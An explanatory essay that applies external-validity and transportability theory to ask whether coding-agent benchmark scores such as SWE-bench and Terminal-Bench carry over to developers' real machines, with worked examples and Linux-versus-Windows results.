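# Do coding agent benchmark results transfer to real developer environments?

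## What benchmarks hold fixed and developers' machines do not

A coding agent is a language model with a program around it that lets it read and edit files and run commands to complete a software task. A developer types a request, perhaps a bug to fix or a feature to add, and the agent works on the code directly. Use has grown fast. About 31% of respondents to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), run by the question-and-answer site for programmers, used AI agents at work at least occasionally. A year later 66% of the respondents who use AI worked with coding agents, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), with Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot the most popular. (The two percentages have different bases, so they give only a rough idea of the growth.)

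People compare coding agents mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. Most well-known benchmarks run in clean Linux installations where the software already works. Many developers have Windows laptops, company firewalls and projects that don't build cleanly, so a good benchmark result may not carry over to their machines.

The harness is the program around the model. It gives the model its tools, instructions and limits, and runs the loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The environment is everything else the agent works in, apart from the request: the operating system, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands), installed software, network, permissions, hardware, codebase and services. Benchmarks usually supply most of the environment as a container, which is an isolated, reproducible package of an operating system's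 files and installed software. The solve rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's result passes the benchmark's tests.

### From a merged change to a graded task

SWE-bench, published in 2023, became the model for later benchmarks on real codebases. Its tasks come from finished work on open-source projects. On GitHub, which hosts many such projects, contributors propose changes as pull requests, and maintainers merge the ones they accept. Many pull requests address an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request.

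Take an invented case. A Python library for handling dates crashes on 29 February. A user files an issue, and a contributor opens a pull request that repairs the code and adds a test for leap days. Once the maintainers have merged it, a benchmark builder can make a task out of it:

1. The builder takes a snapshot of the repository as it stood just before the repair.
2. The builder makes a container that holds the snapshot and all the software it depends on, and checks that the project's tests run there.
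3. The builder runs the tests without the contributor's repair and then with it. The leap-day test fails the first time and passes the second, so it is a fail-to-pass test. Tests that pass both times, say 400 of them on other parts of the library, are pass-to-pass tests.
4. The agent receives the snapshot and the text of the issue. The contributor's repair and the new test stay hidden.
5. When the agent stops, the grading program takes its patch (the set of changes it made to the files) and runs both groups of tests.

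The agent solves the task only if all of those tests pass. A patch that handles leap days but breaks time zones scores zero. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that both groups of tests derive from the original pull request, so they also encode some of its design choices, such as which functions exist and what they accept.

Making the container is the hard part. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *SWE-Compass*, a benchmark of 2,000 tasks in ten programming languages. They started with repositories that had at least 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), more than 200 forks, recent activity and unit tests that run, and kept about 50,000 merged pull requests with clear issues. Software then tried to build containers automatically from each project's configuration files, and about 2% of the builds worked. Thirty experts read the failure logs and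 repaired what they could, which raised the yield to about 8%, or some 4,000 working containers.

More than nine in ten of these projects never made it into a container, although somebody presumably had each one running, since the maintainers merged the change. Xu and colleagues list missing dependencies, version conflicts and operating-system mismatches among the causes of failed builds. Developers run into the same problems, but a benchmark built this way leaves out most of the projects that have them. The filters on stars and forks also exclude companies' private code from the start.

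SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers checked by hand, is even narrower. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python repositories, according to Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*. Xu and colleagues calculate that the average change touches 1.3 files.

### How a Terminal-Bench task differs

Terminal-Bench tests command-line work more broadly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a task as a folder containing an instruction, a container environment and a test script. The task doesn't have to come from a pull request. The agent might have to configure a server or recover a damaged file, and it has to work out the state of the machine, including its files and running processes, before it can plan the steps. When the agent finishes, the test script can check the state of the whole (small) machine, whereas SWE-bench grades a patch to a codebase.

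This brings more of the environment into the task, but the task's writer still chose and froze that environment. The task may also differ from what most developers want from AI. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% used AI to generate code in areas they knew and 61% to debug, while 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

### Scores in mid-2026

The scores below date from June and July 2026, and newer models have come out since. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog, lists results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Wombatech collects results for SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench with larger changes and more languages. Scale AI runs the SWE-bench Pro leaderboards. Snorkel AI (2026) publishes two solve rates for its Senior SWE-Bench. The "basic" rate considers only whether the code behaves correctly, while the "tasteful" rate also considers code quality. *Claude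 Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives the tasteful scores for early July.

| Benchmark | Model | Solve rate | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 93.9% | June 2026 | CodingFleet |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | June 2026 | CodingFleet |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | June 2026 | CodingFleet |
| SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's own harness | Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | June 2026 | Wombatech |
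| SWE-bench Pro, Scale's standard leaderboard | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | June 2026 | Wombatech |
| SWE-bench Pro, Scale's private commercial code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.1% | June 2026 | Wombatech |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic | Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 30 July 2026 | Snorkel AI |
| Senior SWE-Bench, tasteful | Claude Fable 5 | 29.1% | 7 July 2026 | Ehrenberg |

Wombatech attributes the spread in SWE-bench Pro scores, from 47.1% to 80.3%, to differences in harnesses and the choice of tasks. These probably explain part of the spread, but the three scores come from three different models, so we can't tell from them how much.

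Comparing results for a single model gives better evidence. Gorinova and colleagues compared Terminal-Bench leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that its solve rate on the same tasks ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because each harness's developers had good reason to tune it for the leaderboard. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a similar effect. Scores rose significantly in February 2026, when the group upgraded its harness, environments and token limits together. A solve rate therefore depends on the harness, environment and token limits as well as the model, though leaderboards tend to list it under the model's name.

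### What varies outside the container

The table compares the usual benchmark task with the conditions a developer may have. Individual benchmarks differ from the middle column in some rows.

| Feature | Usual benchmark task | Developers' conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and shell | Linux with Bash | Windows with PowerShell, macOS with zsh, many kinds of Linux |
| Tool versions | One set, known to work | Whatever the machine has gathered over the years |
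| Readiness of the project | Dependencies in place and a working test command | A fresh copy, a half-finished installation, tests that no longer run |
| Network | The same for every run | Proxies, private package stores, blocked sites |
| Permissions | Broad, often full control of the container | Locked-down laptops, commands that need a person's approval |
| Hardware | A set share of a server | Laptops with different processors, graphics cards, attached devices |
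| Services | None, or stand-ins inside the container | Company databases, login systems, internal interfaces |
| Codebase | One repository in a clean state | Very large shared repositories, unfinished local changes, instruction files |
| Request | One written text, complete at the start | Short messages that the developer corrects along the way |
| Budget | A set limit on time, steps or tokens | What the developer will pay and wait for |
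| Colleagues | None | People who know why the code is as it is |

Some of these differences break commands. On Linux, `sed -i 's/old/new/' file` replaces text in a file. The macOS version of `sed` requires a backup suffix after `-i`, so it treats `s/old/new/` as the suffix. Windows PowerShell 5.1 doesn't support `&&`, which chains commands in Bash. An agent may recover from such errors in a step or two and lose only a little time, or it may misread the error and try to fix code that wasn't broken.

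Networks can mislead an agent in much the same way. Many companies route traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, inspects it and re-encrypts it under the company's own certificate. A package installer that doesn't trust this certificate won't download anything. The agent should point the installer at the certificate, but can only do so if it recognises the cause. Switching off certificate checks would also allow the download, but it would probably get the developer into trouble.

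A developer's machine may contain unfinished local changes, whereas a benchmark starts from a clean snapshot. In the snapshot, an agent can discard every edit and start again, losing only its own work. On a developer's machine, the same command can destroy hours of the developer's work. The unfinished changes may also make tests fail before the agent has edited anything, so a failing test is no longer a reliable sign that the agent made a mistake.

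Some of the conditions in the right-hand column can make the work easier, so solve rates are not necessarily lower outside the container. An instruction file in the repository gives agents directions on how to build the project, which conventions to follow and what to leave alone, and a good one may prevent many mistakes. A developer who answers questions can help an agent complete a task it would otherwise have failed because the request was vague.

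Which of these conditions developers face depends partly on the size of their employer. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), about 30% of those who answered the question on employer size worked for organisations with 1,000 or more people, where private services and very large shared repositories are more likely. About 27% worked alone or in organisations of fewer than 20.

### Which operating systems developers use

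The operating system is the easiest of these features to count, though survey results depend on who responds. Stack Overflow's 2024 survey had 65,437 respondents. Command Linux reports that 47.6% used Windows for professional work, 31.8% used macOS, and 27.7% used Ubuntu, the most common version of Linux among them, while 16.8% used Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux inside Windows. The shares add up to more than 100% because many developers use several systems.

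The results of a September 2026 poll were very different. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, asked developers on X which operating system they write code on every day. Of about 4,000 who voted, 61.6% chose macOS and 24.2% Linux, according to 快科技's *微软拼命改造Windows讨好开发者* (2026). That leaves about 14% for Windows and anything else.

The two counts were taken two years apart, but the whole profession seems unlikely to have changed that much in that time. The simpler explanation is that Orosz's followers differ from Stack Overflow's visitors. Neither group is a random sample. Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users are more likely to see it, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The 2024 survey is still the better guide to developers in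 general, because it is much larger and reaches well beyond one writer's audience. However, it is old for a field in which agents have spread so recently.

These shares also somewhat overstate the mismatch with benchmarks, because the relevant system is the one where the agent's commands run. A developer with a Mac or Windows laptop may run the code in a Linux container or on a remote Linux server, and the agent may work there too.

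These figures vary too much to support a single conclusion about transfer for all developers. A conclusion needs a target setting, meaning a specific group of developers, tasks and environments. A Linux benchmark could be useful to a team that works entirely on Linux servers but much less useful to a company that makes Windows desktop software.

### Three meanings of transfer

Benchmark results can transfer to a target setting in three ways. The solve rate can carry over, so an agent that solves 80% of benchmark tasks also solves about 80% of the target tasks. The ranking can carry over, so the better agent on the benchmark is also the better one in the target setting. Or the kinds of failure can carry over, so agents fail for the same reasons and in similar proportions.

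A benchmark's ranking of agents can transfer to developers' machines even when its solve rates do not. Suppose agent A solves 80% of a benchmark's tasks and agent B solves 70%, but on a company's Windows laptops A solves 55% and B solves 45%. A manager who bought A because of the leaderboard still chose the better agent. But if A relies heavily on Linux commands, and so solves only 50% on the laptops while B solves 60%, the ranking does not transfer either, and the manager should have bought B.

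Agents can fail for different reasons on developers' laptops than on the benchmark, even when their solve rates and ranking stay the same. An agent might lose some tasks to broken installations and gain as many from a good instruction file. An engineer who studied only the benchmark's failures would then keep improving the agent's bug fixes, when laptop users mostly needed it to get the project running.

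Senior SWE-Bench gives some reason to doubt that a harder environment would hurt every agent about equally and leave their rankings unchanged. Ehrenberg reports that in early July 2026, GPT-5.5 led Claude Fable 5 by 56.8% to 46.5% on the basic solve rate, but Fable 5 led by 29.1% to 15.9% on the tasteful rate, which uses a stricter grading standard. The ranking reversed even though the operating system, network and codebase stayed the same.

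## How the theory of external validity applies to a benchmark score

Social scientists faced the problem of transfer long before anyone tested coding agents. They run an experiment in a few places with people who agree to take part, and a government then wants to know what would happen elsewhere. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) describes a job-training programme for American adults with intellectual disabilities. The programme improved job placement and earnings, but only 5% of the people invited had volunteered, the researchers had screened out two-thirds of the volunteers, and none of the 12 sites was in the South. Benchmark builders select about as heavily. Xu and colleagues got working containers for about 8% of the code changes they started with.

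External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for people, tasks, systems, outcomes and settings other than those studied. Shadish and colleagues treat validity as a property of inferences, not of methods, so the claim "SWE-bench has low external validity" is incomplete unless the writer specifies the setting to which the results are supposed to transfer.

The theory deals with causal effects, and the solve rate on a benchmark like SWE-bench is one. Fail-to-pass tests fail until somebody changes the code, so the success rate without an agent is zero, and the solve rate is the effect of running the agent rather than leaving the code alone. The difference in solve rate between two agents on the same tasks is the effect of replacing one with the other.

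Benchmarks measure these effects unusually well because their operators can reset the container and give exactly the same task to another agent. In an example from Shadish and colleagues, medical researchers studying a special diet have to compare different infants, since one infant can't both follow the diet and not follow it. The main remaining doubt about a benchmark's result is whether the effect is the same elsewhere.

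### Tasks, agents, grading and environments

Shadish and colleagues divide an experiment into units, treatments, outcomes and settings, a scheme they adapted from the psychologist Lee Cronbach. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) uses nearly the same division and attaches a formal assumption to each part. The table applies both schemes to coding agents.

| Part of a study | On a benchmark | In a company, for example | Condition for transfer |
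|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Tasks | Larger and vaguer tasks | After adjustment for measured features, the selection of tasks has no bearing on how well the agent does |
| Treatments | An agent, with its harness and limits | An older version with a lower token limit | Both versions do equally well on average |
| Outcomes | Hidden tests | A reviewer's decision to merge | The agent has the same average effect on both measures |
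| Settings | A Linux container | A Windows laptop behind a proxy | The setting affects success only through features that somebody has measured |

Statistical adjustment can correct for some differences in tasks and environments. Differences in the agent or the grading are harder to correct after a study is over, and Egami and Hartman advise researchers to make treatments and outcomes as close as possible to the real ones from the start. For example, reweighting tasks cannot show what a reviewer would think of code that was graded only by tests. On Senior SWE-Bench, changing the grading standard reversed the order of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

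Shadish and colleagues also describe a threat they call context-dependent mediation, in which the process that explains an effect in one context may not explain it in another. For coding agents, this means the kinds of failure seen on a benchmark may differ from those in real developer environments.

### Drawing where two settings differ

Most writing on external validity lists threats, meaning reasons why a result might not carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, wanted to state the conditions under which a result does carry over. They call this problem transportability. Their main tool is the selection diagram, which records what someone believes about the differences between two settings. For a benchmark and a company, it takes four steps:

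1. Write down the variables: agent, task, environment and success.
2. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. Agent, task and environment all affect success. The environment also affects the tasks, since Windows software has Windows bugs. In ordinary use, both of them affect which agent a developer picks.
3. Add a marker, S, pointing at every variable that may arise differently in the two settings. The company has other environments and other tasks, and its developers choose agents in their own way, so all three of these variables get a marker.
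4. Look at what has no marker. Leaving success unmarked amounts to a claim that the same agent, on the same task in the same environment, succeeds equally often in both settings.

The result looks like this, without the arrows that connect agent, task and environment to each other:

```
S → environment ──┐
S → task ─────────┼──→ success
S → agent ────────┘
```

The marker on the agent doesn't prevent a benchmark result from transferring. Pearl and Bareinboim prove that differences in how people come to receive a treatment don't matter if the experimenter assigned it, which they write as do(agent). Whether the agent was assigned or chosen matters a lot in records of ordinary use. If developers save the hardest jobs for the most expensive agent, that agent may have the lowest success rate and still be the best. A benchmark avoids this problem because every agent gets the same tasks.

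A marker on success is much more serious. The diagram would need one if, for instance, the company's reviewers reject patches that pass every test. Knowing the task and environment would then not be enough to predict the result. If every variable had a marker and nobody knew anything about what the settings share, the company could learn nothing from the benchmark. Many diagrams fall between these extremes, and *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a test that works on any of them.

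### The transport formula

Suppose for now that the company's tasks resemble the benchmark's and only the environments differ. Let e stand for a kind of environment, and let an asterisk mark quantities that belong to the company. The company's solve rate is then:

```
P*(success | do(agent)) = Σe P(success | do(agent), e) × P*(e)
```

In words, take the agent's benchmark solve rate in each kind of environment, multiply it by that kind's share of the company's work, and add up the results. The derivation has three steps:

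1. Split the company's solve rate by environment. It equals the sum over e of `P*(success | do(agent), e) × P*(e | do(agent))`. This is ordinary probability and needs no assumption about the benchmark.
2. Replace the company's solve rate in each kind of environment with the benchmark's, `P(success | do(agent), e)`. This is legitimate if the differences between the settings affect success only through e. Pearl and Bareinboim call a variable with this property S-admissible.
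3. Replace `P*(e | do(agent))` with `P*(e)`. This is legitimate if the choice of agent doesn't change the environment.

Anyone who uses the formula therefore accepts all of the following:

- The company runs the same agent as the benchmark did, with the same model version, harness and limits.
- Success means the same thing in both places.
- The variable e captures every difference between the settings that affects success.
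- The agent does not alter e.
- Every kind of environment found in the company also occurs in the benchmark. This condition is called overlap.
- Somebody knows how common each kind of environment is in the company.

If the tasks differ too, e has to stand for a combination of task and environment, and the shares have to be shares of those combinations. Counting tasks and environments separately could mislead, because the team with the worst machines might also have the hardest tasks.

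Suppose a coding agent solves 70% of tasks in ready environments, where the project's dependencies are in place and its tests run, and 40% in unready ones. On a benchmark where 90% of environments are ready, it would score 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%. In a company where 60% are ready, it would score 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%. The agent's success rate in each type of environment is the same, so the nine-point drop comes from the company's larger share of unready environments.

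Choosing e takes judgement about causes, and data alone can't settle it. Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability "a causal, not statistical notion", and show this with language skills as a stand-in for age. For code, a comparable stand-in is the number of GitHub stars a repository has, which Xu and colleagues used as a filter. Stars don't help an agent, but good documentation might, and popular projects probably have more of it. A company's private repositories have no stars. If they are as well documented as the public ones, the score needs no adjustment, but if they are badly documented, it does. The star counts are the same in both cases, so only someone who knows about the documentation can tell whether to adjust the score.

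### A benchmark with only ready environments

Now suppose that every environment in the benchmark is ready and Agent A scores 70%. The company still does 40% of its work in unready environments, so it needs the agent's solve rate there to apply the formula. The benchmark has no unready environments, so the company can't get that rate by reweighting the benchmark's results.

This is close to the normal situation, because builders of benchmarks like SWE-bench exclude unready environments on purpose.

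The company can still work out limits on agent A's overall solve rate. The rate would be 0.6 × 70% = 42% if the agent solved nothing in unready environments, and 82% if it solved everything there. If the company assumes that missing software never makes a task easier, the range narrows to between 42% and 70%. Testing ten thousand more tasks in ready environments would make the 70% more precise, but narrowing the range further would take some evidence about unready environments.

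Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make a similar point about AI systems that assess people. When two explanations fit all the evidence equally well, more evidence of the same kind can't separate them. If the evidence supports only a range of values, they want regulators to ask whether a decision is justified throughout that range. A company could ask the same about using a coding agent. If the agent pays for itself at a 40% solve rate, the benchmark is good enough, given that missing software never helps the agent. If it has to reach 60%, someone needs to test it in environments that aren't already set up.

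The distinction also matters for method. In an example from Egami and Hartman, researchers test a campaign to raise voter turnout. If the experiment covers both safe and competitive districts, they can reweight the results for a state with a different mix. If it covers only one safe district, they can't predict the campaign's effect in a competitive one without assuming something about why competition matters.

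The same solution exists for agents. If missing command-line tools were the only reason tasks were harder on Windows, researchers could remove those tools from a Linux container and use the results for Windows. But PowerShell also has its own syntax, so this assumption looks false. A similar assumption might be more reasonable for two versions of Linux.

### When a ranking carries over

A company that has already decided to buy an agent may only need to know which one is better. That question is easier to answer, because an error that affects every agent equally doesn't change their ranking.

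Suppose agent A solves 70% of tasks in ready environments and 40% in unready ones, agent B solves 65% and 50%, and agent C solves 60% and 30%. A stays ten points ahead of C whatever the mix of ready and unready environments.

| Share of environments that are ready | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| 90% | 67% | 63.5% | 57% |
| 60% | 58% | 59% | 48% |
| 30% | 49% | 54.5% | 39% |

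Agent A beats agent B on the benchmark, whether 100% or 90% of the benchmark's environments are ready. They tie when two-thirds of environments are ready, and B does better below that. A scores 30 points lower in an unready environment than in a ready one, while B scores only 15 points lower. Statisticians call this difference an interaction between agent and environment. Readiness is an effect modifier, a feature that changes how well an agent does or how much better one agent does than another.

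An interaction doesn't always reverse a ranking. If C were only two points behind A in unready environments, A's lead would shrink as those environments became more common but would never disappear. The ranking reverses only if the agent that scored lower on the benchmark does better in some other kind of environment, and that kind is common enough to outweigh the rest.

Small leads are the most likely to disappear when the environment changes. In CodingFleet's Terminal-Bench scores, Claude Fable 5 was 4.6 points ahead of GPT-5.5, about the same as A's lead over B in ready environments. A modest interaction between agent and environment could cancel a lead of that size. A lead of 30 points would probably remain after most changes of environment.

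Egami and Hartman distinguish generalising the size of an effect from generalising its sign, which needs weaker assumptions. To generalise the sign, researchers deliberately vary the test conditions. They might compare A and B on Linux, on Windows, behind a company proxy and with packages missing. Egami and Hartman's range assumption is that the gap between A and B in the target setting lies between the smallest and largest gaps in the tests. If this holds and A wins every test, A also wins in the target setting. The assumption fails if the company's conditions are further from the usual ones than anything in the tests. Egami and Hartman also provide a statistical test for less complete patterns, such as A being better in at least four conditions out of five.

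This approach seems well suited to coding agents, because running them in many environments costs far less than repeating a political campaign in many countries. It doesn't predict the solve rate the company will get, though, so it can help the company choose an agent but not budget for one.

### Events that the agent causes

An agent's commands may fail more often on some systems than on others, but that does not by itself make failed commands a feature of the environment. An analyst who treated them as one could count the failed commands in a company's sessions, find more than on the benchmark, and give more weight to benchmark sessions that had them.

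This goes wrong because the failures also depend on the agent. On the same Windows laptop, an agent that writes good PowerShell will have fewer failed commands than one that keeps writing Bash. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss the equivalent problem in medicine, where a drug changes a biological marker that in turn affects a disease. The correct weight is how common the marker would be in the new population if people took the drug, rather than how common it is there already.

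Suppose agent A runs into failed commands in 20% of its benchmark sessions. It solves 50% of the tasks in those sessions and 75% in the others, for an overall solve rate of 70%. The company's records show failed commands in 30% of sessions, but they come from agent B, whose developers tuned it for PowerShell. Using the 30% figure, the analyst predicts a solve rate of 67.5% for A. If A's commands would fail in 60% of sessions on the company's machines, the same calculation gives a solve rate of 60%.

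The 50% may not carry over either. A failed command on a Linux benchmark often means the task is hard, but on a Windows laptop it may just be a quoting mistake that the agent fixes at the next step. If so, sessions with failed commands are easier, on average, in the company than on the benchmark. Step 2 of the derivation then no longer works, because the setting still matters even among those sessions.

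It is safest to describe the environment as it was before the agent's first action. That description can include the operating system, the shell and the installed packages. It can include readiness only if somebody checks it at the start. An agent may install missing packages during the session, and a check at the end would miss both the problem and the agent's success in solving it. Failed commands happen after the agent starts, so they don't belong in the description, but they are still useful for explaining why one agent did worse than another.

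### From a benchmark score to code that customers use

So far the argument has covered one step, from an agent's solve rate on a benchmark to its solve rate in a company. Companies often want to infer further that an agent with a high score writes good patches, and that few defects will reach customers because reviewers catch most bad patches. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that each of these inferences can be sound on its own while the conclusion drawn from combining them is unsound.

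Reynolds suggests describing the start and end of each inference in five fields: the object under test, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Even if two studies are both about "coding tasks", they can form a chain only if the end of one matches the start of the next in every field, or if separate evidence covers the difference.

Some chains fail because none of the studies measures a necessary step. In one of Reynolds's invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fake citations in memos from a product that looks up cases by itself. Both figures are correct, but 20% of the final memos are defective because the product overlooked a decisive case, an error that neither study measured. In a real example from Reynolds, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations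 because the tools drew on trusted databases, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for two of them.

Other chains fail even though the studies match in every field. Reynolds's example is again from law, but the same thing could happen with code. Suppose a stronger agent writes 10 defective patches in every 100 and a weaker agent writes 20. Reviewers catch 25 of the 30, or 83%. A manager who applies that rate to both agents expects reviewers to miss about two of the stronger agent's defective patches and about three of the weaker agent's, so the manager chooses the stronger agent. But its defects are subtle, and reviewers catch only 6 of its 10, while they catch 19 of the weaker agent's 20. So they miss four from the stronger agent and one from the weaker, and the manager has chosen the wrong agent by relying on an accurate average.

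An agent's average score can also stay the same while the tasks it fails change. Reynolds reports data from Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In 32 comparisons of models and benchmarks, the median change in the overall score was under one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points. Some of this movement may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Even so, a stable solve rate is weak evidence that an agent is failing the same tasks.

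None of this is arguably new. Reynolds accepts that existing theories of validity can accommodate the principle, and the logic is simple once someone points it out. But the mistake is easy to make because the benchmark's operators, the company and its reviewers each see only part of the chain.

A company can avoid the chain by testing the agent on its own work. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the local result replaces the benchmark rather than confirming it. Testing one agent successfully tells the company about that agent, but not whether benchmark scores predict success there. To find that out, it would have to run several agents with different benchmark scores on the same tasks.

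### When nobody knows which features matter

To use the transport formula, someone has to decide what goes into e. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method assumes researchers know enough to say, at least roughly, where two populations may differ. Shadish and colleagues doubt that many researchers can foresee every condition that matters.

Sometimes even the people who produced a result don't know which details it depends on. In the 1990s a team in Boston reported that a drug called Endostatin shrank tumours. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the effect, even when the team sent them the drug. According to Shadish and colleagues, those laboratories succeeded only after visiting Boston to learn how to make, store and inject it. Similarly, a harness that its developers have adjusted over months of benchmark runs may depend on details of the container that they don't know about.

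The earlier example can show the effect of an unknown feature. Agent A solved 40% of tasks in unready environments. Suppose there are two kinds of unready environment, and nobody has recorded which is which. Agent A solves 60% of tasks when packages are missing and 10% when the network is blocked. The benchmark's unready cases are 60% missing packages and 40% blocked networks, which gives the 40% average.

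| The company's unready environments | Benchmark score | Prediction after reweighting for readiness | Actual solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the benchmark | 67% | 58% | 58% |
| 20% missing packages, 80% blocked networks | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| All missing packages | 67% | 58% | 66% |

In the second row, reweighting reduces the error but still leaves it at eight points. In the third, it increases the benchmark score's error from one point to eight. Correcting for only one difference between two settings can make the estimate less accurate, because the errors from two differences may have been cancelling each other out.

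Adjustment can also make little difference. Egami and Hartman reanalysed an experiment in which canvassers in Miami talked to voters to reduce prejudice against transgender people. After adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity, religion and politics, they estimated that the effect on all adults in Florida would be about the same as in the Miami sample, though with more uncertainty. The original study had found that the effect varied little between people. Similarly, if agents perform about equally well in all of a company's environments, the company can use a benchmark score without adjusting it.

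Even if e is incomplete, the formula gives the company a prediction to test. The company expects the agent to solve 58% of tasks. If the agent solves only 50% in a trial on the company's own machines, something is missing from the diagram, and the breakdown by environment shows where to look. In the second row of the table, the agent would solve 70% of tasks in ready environments, as predicted, but only 20% in unready ones. An engineer who reads the failed sessions in unready environments should soon find the blocked network.

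A trial gives the answer directly, but only for one agent at one time, and new agents appear every few months. Calculating a prediction is still useful because the company's environments change more slowly. Once the company has counted them and knows which features matter, it can combine the same counts with each new agent's results, as long as somebody publishes those results separately for each kind of environment.

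## Experiments on operating systems and shells

Two studies from 2026 report agents' solve rates separately for Linux and Windows, the kind of breakdown needed for the transport formula. Several Microsoft researchers worked on both studies, and both use the same Windows harness, so they aren't fully independent.

### Windows-specific issues from GitHub

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RepoLaunch*, present a tool that builds containers for software projects automatically, on Linux or Windows. They used it to make SWE-bench-Live/Windows, a benchmark of issues that concern Windows in particular. The projects all had more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, and a language model separated the Windows-specific issues from the general ones. Li and colleagues sampled 600 Windows-specific issues from January 2025 to May 2026, then narrowed them down:

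1. A language model removed issues that gave away the solution, or whose tests required something the issue didn't mention. This left 322.
2. RepoLaunch built a working Windows container for 227 of them.
3. For 182 of those, it also found a way to rebuild the project and read the result of each test.
4. Of these, 65 had at least one fail-to-pass test.

About 11% of the issues became tasks, slightly more than the 8% yield of working containers in SWE-Compass. The projects in these tasks run in a clean Windows Server container with their dependencies installed. The benchmark therefore changes the operating system and the shell, but the environments are still set up in advance.

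Li and colleagues tested models on Linux in three harnesses: Claude Code and the open-source SWE-agent and OpenHands. None of the three supports Windows containers, so the team wrote a minimal harness, Win-agent, for Windows. It lets a model view and edit files and run PowerShell commands, much as SWE-agent does with Bash. The table compares Win-agent with SWE-agent. The Linux tasks are general issues from a sister benchmark, SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang, and the Linux score is averaged over six language groups.

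| Model | Linux, SWE-agent | Windows, Win-agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 26.7% | −13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.8% | 21.7% | −13.1 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 28.4% | 30.0% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.0% | 20.0% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 25.9% | 16.7% | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 22.7% | 20.0% | −2.7 |

Claude-4.5-Sonnet solved 30.0% of the Windows tasks and between 27.8% and 28.4% of the Linux tasks, depending on the harness. This contradicts Li and colleagues' statement that success rates on Windows drop for all models, though they add that Claude "remains robust" there. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus also did slightly better on Windows than on Linux with the Claude Code harness, where it solved 18.3% of the tasks.

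The agents also failed for somewhat different reasons on Windows. Li and colleagues read 100 failed runs to identify types of failure, then used GPT-5.2 to classify all the failures. On both systems, agents often failed to find the code that needed changing. On Windows, a larger share of failures came from agents that couldn't run the project or reproduce the reported problem, and a smaller share came from faulty repairs.

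These are shares of failures, so a fall in one type's share raises the others. Li and colleagues think the repairs really were easier on Windows, because many issues there only required changes such as converting a Linux file path or replacing a Bash command with a PowerShell one. If so, the easier repairs partly offset the effect of the harder environment on the scores, and the same agents might lose more than 13 points on Windows with repairs as difficult as those on Linux.

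### Applying the transport formula

GPT-5.5 led Claude-4.5-Sonnet on Linux and trailed it on Windows, so their ranking in a company should depend on how much of its work involves Windows. If w is the share of Windows tasks, the transport formula gives:

```
GPT-5.5:            40.0% × (1 − w) + 26.7% × w
Claude-4.5-Sonnet:  28.4% × (1 − w) + 30.0% × w
```

GPT-5.5 leads by 11.6 points at w = 0 and trails by 3.3 points at w = 1. The two tie when w = 11.6 / (11.6 + 3.3), or about 78%.

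| Share of Windows tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude-4.5-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0% | 28.4% |
| 25% | 36.7% | 28.8% |
| 75% | 30.0% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 26.7% | 30.0% |

The data don't show that a company with Windows on nearly every laptop should choose Claude-4.5-Sonnet, even though the arithmetic favoring that model is correct.

The main problem is the meaning of "Windows task". In this benchmark it means an issue that is specific to Windows, attempted on Windows. Developers with Windows laptops presumably spend most of their time on ordinary bugs and features that have nothing to do with the operating system. The benchmark has no results for that kind of work:

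| | Agent works on Linux | Agent works on Windows |
|---|---|---|
| General issue | SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang | No results |
| Windows-specific issue | No results | SWE-bench-Live/Windows |

The formula can only reweight combinations of task and environment that somebody has tested. The company mostly needs results for the top right cell, which nobody has tested, so the overlap condition fails and no choice of w will fix it. The dataset mixes task and environment deliberately, and SWE-bench-Live describes it as a test of both Windows-specific knowledge and PowerShell operation. That combination is reasonable to test, but readers can't tell from the score which of the two a model lacks.

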